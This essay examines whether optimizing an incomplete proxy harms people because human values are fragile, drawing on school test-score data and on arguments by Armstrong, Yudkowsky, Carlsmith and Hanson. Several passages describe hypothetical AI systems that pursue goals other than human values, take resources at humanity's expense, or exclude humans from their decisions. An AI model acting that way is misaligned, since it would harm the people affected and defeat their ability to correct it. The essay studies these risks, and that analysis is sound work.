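# Is Human Value Fragile? How Far the Harm of Optimizing a Proxy Depends on What Is Valued

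## What it means to optimize an incomplete objective

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a function that scores outcomes, and engineers build or train a system to make that score as high as possible. Nobody knows how to write an objective that covers everything people care about, so engineers pick something they can measure and leave out the rest. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops tracking the goal once people make it the target. Many AI safety researchers also fear that a capable system could optimize the measure so strongly that it ruins whatever the measure left out. They disagree about whether this would happen because human values are unusually fragile or because strong optimization would do the same to almost any values.

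### Test scores as a proxy

The basic terms are easiest to explain with schools. The US No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test pupils every year in reading and mathematics, publish each school's results, and penalize schools whose scores stayed low. Parents want their children to learn to read and calculate, but also to know some history, get some exercise, have friends and do reasonably well in adult life.

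A person's *true utility*, T, is the function that scores states of the world by everything that person cares about. The *proxy*, P, is the function that someone tells or trains the system to maximize instead of T. Here the system is a school district and P is its test results. A *feature* is a measurable way in which states of the world differ that may affect T, such as how well a class reads or how many minutes of science it gets. Time spent on science is an *unmentioned feature* because it affects T but does not appear in P. Its *floor*, the lowest level it can reach, is zero minutes a week.

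Districts did move towards that floor. The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports on a survey of 349 districts, about five years after the law took effect. Forty-four percent of districts had added time for English or mathematics while cutting something else. Districts that cut social studies reduced it from an average of 239 minutes a week to 164, and those that cut science reduced it from 226 to 152. Art and music, physical education and recess lost between 40 and 57 minutes. A typical cut was about a third, so most of these districts stopped well short of zero.

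The Center counted minutes as districts reported them, so its figures don't show whether the change left the children worse off. An hour of reading may do a nine-year-old more good than the hour of social studies it replaced.

### Shortfall and decline

People use "Goodhart's law" for two different claims. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), pulls them apart in *The reverse Goodhart problem*. Let *a* be the state of the world at the start, *p* the state in which P is highest, and *b* the state in which T is highest. Then:

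- shortfall = T(*b*) − T(*p*)
- decline = T(*a*) − T(*p*)

The *shortfall* is how much less T results from maximizing P than from maximizing T. Armstrong calls this side of the problem a tautology, and it very nearly is one. By definition, no state scores higher than *b* on T, so the shortfall cannot be negative, and it is zero only when maximizing P also maximizes T.

The *decline* is the amount by which maximizing P lowers T from its starting value. It is negative if people end up better off than they started, even if they could have done better still. Armstrong points out that for any T that falls when a system maximizes P, one can construct another T that rises. The decline can never exceed the shortfall, because T(*b*) is at least as high as T(*a*), but the shortfall can be large even when there is no decline.

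The following example is adapted from a 2019 forum discussion of Goodhart's law. Suppose a school week has 20 hours available for teaching. The school spends *x* hours on tested subjects and *y* hours on everything else, and P equals *x*. At the start *x* is 2 and *y* is 10, so 8 hours are unused. The last two columns of the table below give T for two sets of parents, one that thinks an hour of the other subjects is worth two hours of the tested ones and one that thinks it is worth half an hour.

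| | x | y | P | T = x + 2y | T = x + y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 | 7 |
| Idle hours all go to tested subjects | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| P at its maximum | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first set of parents gains for a while and then loses. Their decline is 2, and their shortfall is 20, since a week spent entirely on the other subjects would have given them 40. The second set gains throughout and has no shortfall. P rises steadily past the point where the first set starts to lose, so P alone doesn't show where that point is. If the school had started with no idle hours, T would have fallen for the first set from the first hour moved.

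In real schools, too, optimizing a proxy has had both good and bad effects. In the 1990s Texas rated every public school Low-Performing, Acceptable, Recognized or Exemplary, mainly by the share of pupils who passed state tests, and raised the required pass rates over time. A school could therefore be safe one year and on the edge of a different rating the next. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, used those changes to compare successive year groups within the same school. The effects fell mostly on pupils who had failed an exam in eighth grade. Where the school was trying to avoid the bottom rating, those pupils became 1.9 percentage points more likely to attend a four-year college and earned about $300 a year more at age 25. Where the school was trying to reach Recognized, they became 1.8 points less likely to attend and earned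 $748 less. These figures come from *When Does Accountability Work?*, the researchers' article for general readers in Education Next.

Both groups of schools faced the same tests, and their pupils stood to gain the same things, but the easiest way to raise P differed. Schools near the bottom were large and had many failing pupils, so they could hardly raise their pass rates without teaching more mathematics. Schools near the Recognized line were smaller and needed to change only a few scores. Some classified weak pupils as eligible for special education, which removed those pupils' scores from the count; the rate of new classifications among low scorers more than doubled. This was not a randomized trial, and college attendance and earnings are themselves only measures, though they are much closer to T than a tenth-grade pass rate is.

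### Four ways for a measure and a goal to come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when the proxy is optimized, and sorts these effects by mechanism.

- Regressional: P equals T plus some noise, so anyone who selects for high P selects partly for noise. The schools with the best scores in a given year tend to be good schools that also got lucky.
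- Extremal: very high values of P occur in conditions unlike those in which people saw P and T move together, and the old relationship may not hold there.
- Causal: someone acts on the measure, or on something that links it to the goal, and the action itself breaks the link. A teacher who alters grades raises P and teaches nobody anything.
- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, respond to the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, officials paid for dead cobras and residents bred cobras to collect the bounty. The Texas reclassifications fit here, with the state setting the measure and schools gaming it.

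A collapse of this sort does not by itself mean that T declines. In the simplest regressional model, where the noise follows a normal distribution, the selected cases have less T than their P suggests but still more than an unselected group would have. The other three mechanisms can lower T but need not. For example, Manheim and Garrabrant say that when a teacher drills general test-taking skills, the overall result may be no worse than if nobody had optimized at all.

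Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* reports that gains on high-stakes tests outpace gains on low-stakes ones, which suggests that the high-stakes scores overstate what pupils have mastered. This is good evidence against trusting those scores as a proxy for learning, but it doesn't show whether pupils now know less than they did before. Evidence on test scores often has this limitation.

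### Complexity, fragility and three kinds of error

Writers on AI risk often conflate two claims about human values. *Complexity of value* is the claim that what people care about has no short description. The philosopher William Frankena listed things people seem to value for their own sake, among them life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and few look reducible to the others. *Value fragility* is the claim that strongly optimizing a slightly wrong version of people's values destroys most of what they care about.

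Neither claim implies the other. Someone who cares about a thousand separate things and adds up the scores has complex values, but optimizing an objective that omits one of them may do that person very little harm, provided the omitted feature cannot fall far below its starting level. Conversely, T = *xy* takes one line to write down, but optimizing an objective that includes only *x* could still drive *y*, and therefore T, to zero.

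"Slightly wrong" also covers more than one kind of mistake. Armstrong shows this in *On the fragility of values* with a toy model in which T equals the smallest of a hundred valuable components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. If the designers forget autonomy when they write P, the system has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, and T will probably end up at zero even though the other ninety-nine components were right.

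Now suppose the designers remember all hundred components but add a small error W, which always lies between 0 and 1, so that P is T + W. The system picks the state where T + W is highest. That state can have a lower T than the best available state only if a higher W makes up the difference. T therefore falls short by at most 1, which is negligible if T runs into the thousands.

The toy model is harsh. A commenter on the post objected that, under such a T, a tiny loss in one component could outweigh a thousandfold gain in nearly all the others. The reassurance in the model's second half covers only mistakes that stay bounded. A one percent error in a weight is multiplied by the feature's value, so the mistake can grow without limit if the feature can. Wrong definitions are even harder to classify. A definition of happiness that doesn't require a conscious being to have it looks like a minor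 slip, but in effect it leaves out a feature.

Another kind of error can occur even when T is described correctly, because a system can know what people value and still pursue something else. School principals in Texas presumably knew that most weak pupils needed more mathematics, but the rating still gave some principals a reason to exclude those pupils from the count. A more accurate account of what education is for would not have changed that reason. Similarly, if an AI system understands human values well but its training has given it other aims, a longer list of values will not change what it pursues.

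### Armstrong's remark

In a short 2019 post, Armstrong discussed what people can learn from the mere existence of Goodhart's law. He argued that if people expect maximizing P to leave them worse off than some default course of action, they already know something about T, because maximizing P would work well for many conceivable utility functions. An AI system could, he said, use this knowledge when deciding how hard to push P. A commenter restated the argument in steps, one of which was that blindly maximizing a proxy generally has lower expected value than methods that avoid doing so.

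Armstrong objected to the words "in general", replying that "this is only true for the kind of things humans typically care about" and not for utility functions at large. The commenter agreed that some utility functions avoid the problem, but maintained that for the vast majority of agents, human or not, proxies would break down under heavy optimization.

Distinguishing the shortfall from the decline resolves part of this disagreement, since the shortfall is general in just the way the commenter said. The decline is still in dispute. If Armstrong is right, the danger reflects a particular fact about people, which designers can learn and build into the system. If the commenter is right, designers have to worry about how hard a system optimizes almost regardless of what anyone values.

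There are four main answers. In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future that did not inherit human morals in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. Armstrong thinks the harm depends on what people value, and would be mild or absent if their values had a different shape. Others attribute the harm to optimization itself, which takes the world out of the conditions under which P and T moved together. Still others expect systems that learn their values from people, and that people can correct along the way, to match human values closely enough to keep the loss small.

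## The view that human value is fragile

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) claims that a future would be almost worthless without a detailed and reliable inheritance of human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to criticize and revise their morals. Yudkowsky said that this claim relied on more of his earlier blog posts than any other statement he could pick. If it is right, a system that maximizes a slightly wrong P causes a decline as well as a shortfall, because it leaves T near zero, below its present level.

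In Yudkowsky's view, a good future need not look human. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand, and he expects roughly that if things go right. If the future doesn't inherit human values, he expects it to be dull. His standard example is a universe that an AI has filled with paperclips because making them is its only goal. Writers on AI risk now use "paperclipper" for any agent whose ideal future would be worthless to the speaker.

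### Futures with one thing missing

Most of the post's argument consists of examples in which an agent has nearly all of human values and lacks one.

If the agent lacks boredom, the human wish not to do the same thing over and over, it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. If it knows which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, it feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend when none of this has happened. If it values everything people value except subjective experience, it makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this last kind of agent is possible, since consciousness still confuses him.

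He concludes that more than one omission, though not every omission, would by itself make the future worthless.

Yudkowsky thinks most possible agents, however intelligent, would seek novelty only as long as exploring helped them achieve their goals. For example, someone with ten thousand dinners ahead of them and fifty restaurants in town could try each restaurant a few times and then eat at the best one for the rest of their life. People keep wanting new things after that point because evolution gave them a taste for novelty itself. A very intelligent agent also wouldn't decide that its goals were mistaken and rewrite them. An agent that wants paperclips picks whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and changing its goal would rarely do that.

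Other readers find the thesis provincial and say a galaxy of agents with their own goals would be fine whatever those goals were. Yudkowsky replies that these readers are picturing aliens who are conscious, enjoy themselves, learn things and make choices, and so have already filtered the possibilities through their own values without noticing. This seems right as a reply to someone who claims to have no preferences about the future. It doesn't show how narrow the range of acceptable futures is, because a person could insist on consciousness and enjoyment and be fairly flexible about the rest.

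### From one omission to any small error

Yudkowsky has also made a broader claim, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky argues that if an AI follows an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value it creates "falls off rapidly" as the specification is mutated. An AI with 950 of the thousand bytes might produce none of the value rather than 95 percent of it.

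The examples above don't establish this. Each of them deletes something important, whereas a random mutation might only change the weight of music relative to sport by one percent. (Katja Grace, who also writes on AI risk, has objected that they are quite specific kinds of "slightly different".) To get from the examples to the thesis, Yudkowsky needs an argument with roughly these premises:

1. T depends on many features, and few of them reduce to the others.
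2. Some features are indispensable: without one of them, T is close to zero however much there is of everything else.
3. P leaves out or misdescribes at least one indispensable feature.
4. A strong optimizer can reach states very unlike any in which people compared P with T, and where P is highest, nothing keeps the missing feature in place.
5. Nobody stops the optimizer on the way there.

The boredom, reality and consciousness cases support the claim that some features are indispensable. No thought experiment can show whether a realistic P would miss one, because that depends on how people build AI systems.

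The claim about distant states also has support outside Yudkowsky's circle. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

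An optimizer usually changes variables its objective ignores because they take up resources that could improve the objective. In the 20-hour school week, where *n* is 2 and *k* is 1, hours spent on untested subjects could go to tested ones. When an ignored variable doesn't take up such resources, moving it in a particular direction doesn't improve the objective.

In *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Armstrong remarks that Russell's statement isn't immediately obvious. He thinks it likely holds when the system pushes the variables in its objective to values that nobody would encounter naturally, but it might fail when those variables only need to take plausible values. So the strength of the optimization matters, as well as what the objective omits. Russell allows for exceptions by saying "often" and "may", and an extreme value of a neglected variable does little harm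 if T hardly depends on it.

Carlsmith looked for a formal argument for fragility and found nothing closer than extremal Goodhart, the case in which very high values of P occur only in unfamiliar conditions. He reconstructs the argument like this. Within a restricted set of states, T and P are similar enough to be correlated. Extreme optimization searches a much larger set, and there the correlation breaks down. Learning that P is at its maximum then gives no information about T, so the best estimate of T is its average over the whole space:

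E[T | P is maximal] ≈ E[T]

A random arrangement of the matter in the universe is worth almost nothing to anyone, so the right-hand side is close to zero. Carlsmith calls this imprecise and says it needs a much better explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

This argument has a stronger conclusion than Russell's, and one that is harder to believe in general. On Russell's account, the features included in P do well while the neglected ones suffer, whereas on the extremal account P stops being evidence about T at all. But if P correctly measures ninety-nine of the hundred things someone cares about, a maximal P is surely some evidence about those ninety-nine. A complete breakdown seems more plausible when P tracks its features only indirectly, through signs that stop correlating with them under optimization.

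### The same argument between two people

The extremal argument also doesn't require P and T to differ by any minimum amount. Carlsmith points out that it should therefore apply between people. Suppose T is one person's utility function, P is another's, and the second person becomes powerful enough to rearrange the universe to their taste. If even a small difference is enough to ruin the result, the first person should expect a worthless universe.

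Some of the differences between people's values are large. Several of Carlsmith's friends endorse repeating the best experience forever, or living inside a machine that supplies perfect experiences, and these are two of the futures Yudkowsky offers as examples of lost value. If these friends would still think so after reflection, they are paperclippers relative to him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, mostly agree about ordinary life with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it. Even the classical utilitarians might split into groups with slightly different ideas of optimal pleasure, each of which finds the others' universe worthless.

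Carlsmith illustrates this with an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander. On the San Francisco area's rail network, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes from Balboa Park to West Oakland. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line goes to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, moral systems agree on familiar cases because people built them to fit those cases, so that agreement is little evidence that they will agree on unfamiliar ones.

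The economist Robin Hanson had already made a related criticism. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, people's descendants will soon have quite different values, with or without AI, and may hold more power than older people who are still alive. Hanson reports that most people who answered him worry far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans. They assume the humans would still share much more of what they value, he says, but can't say much about why.

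*AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) adds that future AIs are literally humanity's descendants, and that natural selection does not favor fighting one's descendants for being strange. This is a poor reason to stop worrying, because what natural selection favors and what a person values are different things, as Yudkowsky's account of boredom illustrates.

Carlsmith divides Hanson's criticism into two claims in another essay from the same series. The first is that AIs will be fairly similar to people, which he finds under-argued. Hanson expects companies to design AIs for human-shaped jobs, and expects law and social incentives to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith doesn't think that fitting into the economy guarantees human-like values, or that the law will keep protecting humans if AIs hold most of the hard power. He takes the second claim, that future humans will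 be very different, more seriously, but doubts that it supports Hanson's conclusion. If later generations would build a world that is worthless by present standards, that would give a person who cares about the future a reason to want more influence over those generations, and would not make the AI problem any smaller.

Hanson asks whether people today aren't glad that the ancient Greeks failed to control the values of later generations. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone, even someone who wanted to maximize suffering, would be glad of the process that gave them their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad of how values changed. One might hope that Aristotle would come to see that slavery was wrong. Hanson can't easily say this, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change.

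Defenders of fragility could therefore accept that most people are paperclippers relative to each other. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. A person's own values shift a little whenever they read a book or fall in love, so by the same reasoning only their present self would be fit to rule. He is clear that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, and he himself thinks a great many people would produce something far better than paperclips.

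Defenders could instead explain why differences between humans are exempt. The usual suggestion is that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Nobody has shown that people's shared bodies, genes and ways of growing up are enough to make their values converge. Yudkowsky's own reasons for pessimism about AI also make convergence harder to defend. He says that reality corrects false beliefs but not utility functions, so minds that reflect on their values can end up with many different ones. This applies as much to human minds as to artificial ones. Another suggestion is that people's selfish wants would take fairly few resources to satisfy, so their more impartial values would then guide what they do. Carlsmith asks why we couldn't then build AIs whose wants are also easy to satisfy.

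The second course looks better, and the premises already include the most promising exemption. Most people want the same indispensable things and disagree about how much of each they want. Suppose one person's utility function is T = *xy*, where *x* and *y* have to add up to 100. The best split is 50 and 50, which gives 2,500. A second person, who weights the two differently and has the utility function *x*³*y*², would choose 60 and 40, which gives the first person 2,400, or 4 percent less. A third, who doesn't value *y* at all, would choose 100 and 0, which leaves the first person with nothing.

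But accepting this exemption narrows the thesis. Its defenders can then say only that omitting an indispensable feature is fatal, not that almost any slight error is. They also can't extend the exemption to every human being, given Carlsmith's friends. And an AI that wanted the same indispensable things would qualify for it too. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from the idea that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably can too, although nobody yet knows how to write code that would give them the right motives.

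It may also be that people are safe from each other mainly because none of them can rearrange the universe. Carlsmith thinks this makes alignment look like a problem of the balance of power as much as one of values. Matthew Barnett went further in a comment on his essay, arguing that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for those already here, ordinary population growth would be bad for them. He doubts that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He allows that AIs could still be dangerous if they were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. Carlsmith is less reassured by there being many AIs. If one wants staples, another wants thumbtacks, and together they hold nearly all the power, it helps humans little that neither is a dictator.

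### Understanding values and wanting them

The fragility thesis does not imply that an AI will fail to understand what people value. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his older essay about a device that grants wishes, Yudkowsky says that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. His point was that human values are algorithmically complex, which affects how much one has to get a machine to *want*.

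A chatbot that answers moral questions sensibly is therefore unsurprising on his view, and poor evidence against it. A system's behavior is better evidence, but defenders of the view discount much of that too. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the institute, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die (*IABIED Book Review* quotes the passage in full). In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the book's online supplement, they write that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not thereby 95 percent nice. They think good behavior in training is fairly weak evidence of what a much smarter system will do when it has many more options.

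That may be so, but then it is hard to see what behavior by a current system could count against them. Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled their critique of the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists it and a short review by the philosopher Will MacAskill among the main published responses. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), complains more mildly that people worried about alignment often treat bad behavior by AI systems as evidence that the problem is hard, but don't treat the more common good behavior as evidence that it is easier.

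### What defenders argued in 2025

The supplement repeats the 2009 example of an AI that values everything humans value except novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares now say they don't find this outcome plausible, because engineers who could get everything else right would almost surely be able to keep the AI from acting before they had finished. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show that an agent can share many human desires and still produce a catastrophe if it lacks a crucial one and can exclude humans from its decisions.

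Most of the page discusses a more hopeful idea, that an AI might pick up millions of preferences from its training data, including one for "free people getting what they want". If it spent even a billionth of the universe's resources on that, humanity could live quite well. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this for two reasons. First, the AI's other preferences would interfere with this one, much as people who like nature would still remove some parasites from it. Second, the phrase can be read in many ways. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the moral views of the 2020s forever, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They think such possibilities don't occur to most people because they are used to dealing with other humans, with whom they share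 an "enormous reef of values". This in effect answers Carlsmith's question about what exempts human differences, though they mention it in passing and don't argue for it.

They also demand less precision than the older slogans suggest. They say nobody needs to list every human desire and give it the right weight, an approach they call ridiculously doomed. In principle, one could point an AI at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. They don't believe current training methods can achieve this, least of all under time pressure. They consider it much more important that an AI be willing to let humans correct their mistakes.

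Part of their argument for expecting extinction doesn't depend on human value being fragile. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This requires only indifference and competition for resources, which is close to Russell's point about neglected variables. The argument needs fragility to answer people who reply that an AI trained on human writing won't be indifferent and will care about roughly the right things.

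Carlsmith argues in his 2025 essay that the book relies on such a premise without stating it explicitly enough. He reads its argument as a version of an older worry that an AI's motives have to be "exactly right". He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world of roughly no value. But he denies that developers need to build AIs with such goals. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which he thinks leaves more room for error. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such an AI is the better target for now, but expect the attempt to build one to fail.

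## The view that the harm depends on what people value

Armstrong agrees that maximizing a simple proxy would probably go badly for people, but he disagrees with both Yudkowsky's critics and his defenders about how much can be concluded from this about proxies in general. He thinks someone with different values could give the same proxy to the same powerful system and end up much better off. He developed this view in several forum posts between 2019 and 2021, including *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), which prompted his remark about what humans typically care about.

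### What people reveal by expecting a decline

Let W = T − P be the error in the proxy. Suppose an AI knows P exactly, but all it knows about W is that it may not be zero. Armstrong represents this ignorance as symmetry, so that any given W is exactly as likely as its negative, −W. (W is a whole function, so it can be positive in one state of the world and negative in another.) The AI looks for the policy π, or plan of action, with the highest expected T:

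E[T | π] = E[P | π] + E[W | π]

The last term averages to zero over everything W might be, because each W cancels against −W. Only P is left, so the AI should maximize the proxy as hard as it can. Knowing that the proxy is wrong doesn't help if it is equally likely to be wrong in either direction.

People don't think both directions are equally likely. Armstrong's example is a nail factory where T is the number of true nails and P is the number of straight pieces of metal. As a powerful system takes over more of the world's metal production, P keeps rising and T falls sharply. But under symmetry, the AI must take the goal P − W, which equals 2P − T, as seriously as T. This goal gives one point for a true nail and two for a straight piece of metal that isn't a nail. Armstrong says goals like this don't really make sense as candidates for what people want. Anyone who rejects 2P − T for that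 reason knows something about T that the AI in the model doesn't.

The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the two goals come apart.

| | P (straight pieces) | T (true nails) | W = T − P | 2P − T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Modest expansion | 200 | 150 | −50 | 250 |
| P at its maximum | 1,000 | 10 | −990 | 1,990 |

The person who wants nails has a decline of 90. The person with the odd goal gains 1,890 and has only a small shortfall, because a thousand pieces with no true nails among them would have scored 2,000.

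To state the expectation of a decline formally, let π₀ be some default policy and π* the policy that maximizes P. People who fear the proxy believe that E[T | π₀] > E[T | π*]. Substituting P + W for T and rearranging gives:

E[W | π₀] − E[W | π*] > C, where C = E[P | π*] − E[P | π₀]

C can't be negative, because no policy yields more P than π*. The condition therefore requires W to fall by more than P rises. In the table, P rises by 900 and W falls by 990, so the condition holds. For the odd goal, the error has the opposite sign and rises by 990, so the condition fails.

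This condition rules out at least half of the possible errors, measured by probability, because whenever some W satisfies it, −W violates it, and the two are equally likely. It usually rules out more than half. For example, if W falls by 500, then T ends at 500, which is still better than the 100 at the start, so this W fails the condition, and so does −W.

The AI should now maximize P + W′, where W′ is the average of the remaining errors. An average of errors that satisfy the condition also satisfies it, so P + W′ is lower under π* than under the default, and the AI will not choose π*. It avoids the worst policy using only the information that maximizing P would be worse than the default.

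Armstrong adds that C gets larger as the agent gets more powerful, so the most powerful agents face the tightest restriction on W. He suggests that a weaker agent might get the same benefit if its designers defined π* as a miraculous policy under which everything works out unexpectedly well. People must still be confident that even a perfect maximizer would leave them worse off, and that extra information can't come from the algebra.

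### Goals that gain from the proxy

Armstrong generalized the odd nail goal in *The reverse Goodhart problem* (2021). For any T and P that roughly agree in familiar conditions but diverge badly under optimization, the mirrored goal is M = 2P − T. In familiar conditions T is about equal to P, so M is too. When T grows more slowly than P, M grows faster than P. Once T starts to fall, M grows more than twice as fast as P.

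M is an artificial goal, so Armstrong also gives a more natural case. A total or average utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum or the highest average of well-being, has a system maximize the well-being of whoever is worst off. Suppose three people start at levels 2, 10 and 12, which average 8. If the system raises the lowest level to 50, everyone is at 50 or above, so the average is too.

This example works only if the optimization is strong enough. If the system can't do better than put everyone at 5, the average falls from 8 to 5. One commenter raised a similar doubt. Suppose a system gives 90 percent of the weight to the worst off and uses the rest to limit its side effects. The commenter expected average welfare to fall if the system switched to giving the worst off all the weight. A total utilitarian also has to assume a fixed population, since the system might raise the lowest level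 by reducing the number of people. But if the population is fixed, the usual advice to optimize a proxy only mildly could be bad here, because the system might stop before everyone gained.

Armstrong's general recipe is to let P be a conservative version of T, such as log T, scaled to match T in the normal range. Another commenter found this "a bit fishy". If outcomes are certain, a system that maximizes log T acts the same as one that maximizes T, and T grows faster than P only because P uses a compressed scale. The two systems can act differently when outcomes are uncertain. The one maximizing log T would take a guaranteed T of 40 over an even chance of 10 or 100, giving up 15 in expected T.

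The same commenter still thought reverse Goodhart effects were possible and suggested T = *x*² + *y* with P = *x*. As *x* grows, neglecting *y* loses a smaller share of T. The commenter compared this to a game with a beginner strategy and an expert strategy, where skill at the expert strategy becomes a better measure of overall skill as players improve.

### What makes human values vulnerable

If some goals do well under a proxy, people need a reason to expect that their own won't. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) looks for such a reason, starting with a case where ignoring a possible goal does no damage.

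A robot moves along a row of three squares. One possible reward function gives a point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for every turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 percent to the left function and 49.9 percent to the right, and it can't learn any more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

This looks like a standard Goodhart failure, because a tiny difference in probability makes the robot ignore one function. Armstrong argues that a person who wanted the robot on the right would have agreed to the policy before knowing which function was more probable. Picking one side for good gives that person an expected 50 points in 100 turns. Shuttling back and forth gives 25, because the robot spends half of its turns in the middle. The person who wanted the robot on the right ends up with nothing, but they would also have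 had nothing if the robot had stayed in the middle, so they are no worse off.

Armstrong then lists what is different about the cases people worry about. One item is a mistake in method, which is to maximize the single most probable function instead of the probability-weighted average of all of them. The others depend at least partly on what people value:

- Human values are complicated. If the AI favors simple hypotheses, it will give the true T too little probability, or T may not be among its candidates at all.
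- They are hard to satisfy. It is easier to raise a recorded variable called "humans have flourishing lives" than to give people flourishing lives, so an AI that is unsure which one matters may put most of its effort into the variable.
- They have diminishing returns, which the AI's candidates may leave out.
- Some of the things people might value conflict with each other, so that serving one actively damages another.

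Armstrong compares the second problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. When an AI considers many functions, some are bound to be unusually easy to increase, and it focuses on those. He proposes putting all the functions on a common scale. He thinks this removes the problem, although every known way of doing it introduces small distortions. He has no such solution for the first problem, which he considers the hardest condition to meet.

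Armstrong illustrates diminishing returns by saying that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. He suggests a more general test. If two small changes cancel out and leave the world about as good as before, making both a million times larger will usually leave it much worse. He thinks that people know this about their own values, and that they fear Goodhart outcomes because the objectives they discuss are linear.

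He shows the effect by changing the robot's rewards slightly. After *n* turns on a square, the next turn there gives a reward of 1/(log *n* + 1) instead of 1. He also has the robot discount later rewards, so that it doesn't put off a decision forever. The best policy now visits both sides infinitely often, however uneven the robot's beliefs are, as long as neither probability is zero.

"Infinitely often" can still mean very rarely. With natural logarithms and nearly equal probabilities, a patient robot soon crosses to the other side, because after 100 turns another turn on the left is worth only about 0.18 points. But if the robot is 99 percent sure of the left function, it does not cross until a turn on the left is worth about a hundredth of a point, which takes more than 10⁴² turns. Diminishing returns therefore give little practical protection to a T that the AI considers improbable, which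 makes the bias towards simple hypotheses more serious.

A commenter also pointed out that the rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate would cause a milder version of the same problem. If the AI averages over many candidate rates, the functions whose returns diminish slowly may dominate. Armstrong replied that designers should rescale those functions as well.

For the last item on the list, Armstrong gives the robot other squares to choose from. The table shows what the robot gets per turn on each.

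| Square | If T rewards left | If T rewards right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.501 |
| Compromise | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| Conflict | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.702 |

If there is a compromise square, the robot stays there, even though it still assigns the left function a higher probability. If there is a conflict square instead, it goes there, and the person who wanted it on the right does worse than if it had stayed in the middle. This loss is real and comes from how the two possible goals interact.

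Armstrong at first described the two cases as positive-sum and negative-sum. A commenter noticed that the conflict square has the larger sum, 1.4 against 1.2, and Armstrong corrected the post. He now distinguishes the cases by the available trade-offs. A small error in the AI's beliefs does little damage if a compromise achieves most of what is possible for every candidate goal, but it can push the outcome to one extreme if the only alternatives are the extremes and mixtures of them.

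Rohin Shah posted an Alignment Newsletter summary in the comments, in which Flo worried that limited resources would make these interactions negative. Armstrong answered that people trade for mutual benefit under limited resources all the time, and that the real problem was antagonistic preferences, like those of a negative utilitarian and someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible. This seems right for goals that only compete for resources, as long as the AI gives each goal some weight. It gives no weight to an unmentioned feature, so it has no reason to trade on that feature's behalf.

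### Whether the mirrored goal is rigged

Several commenters on *The reverse Goodhart problem* thought that M proved nothing, because Armstrong had built it out of the proxy, P. One called this cheating and understood Goodhart's law as describing how people choose proxies. People can't measure their goal, so they pick something that has correlated with it in the past, but the correlation will almost certainly fail at the extremes. M contains P by construction, so it is no surprise that M rises with P.

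Armstrong replied that the construction works equally well in reverse. Since T = 2P − M, someone who started with M could complain that T was the rigged goal.

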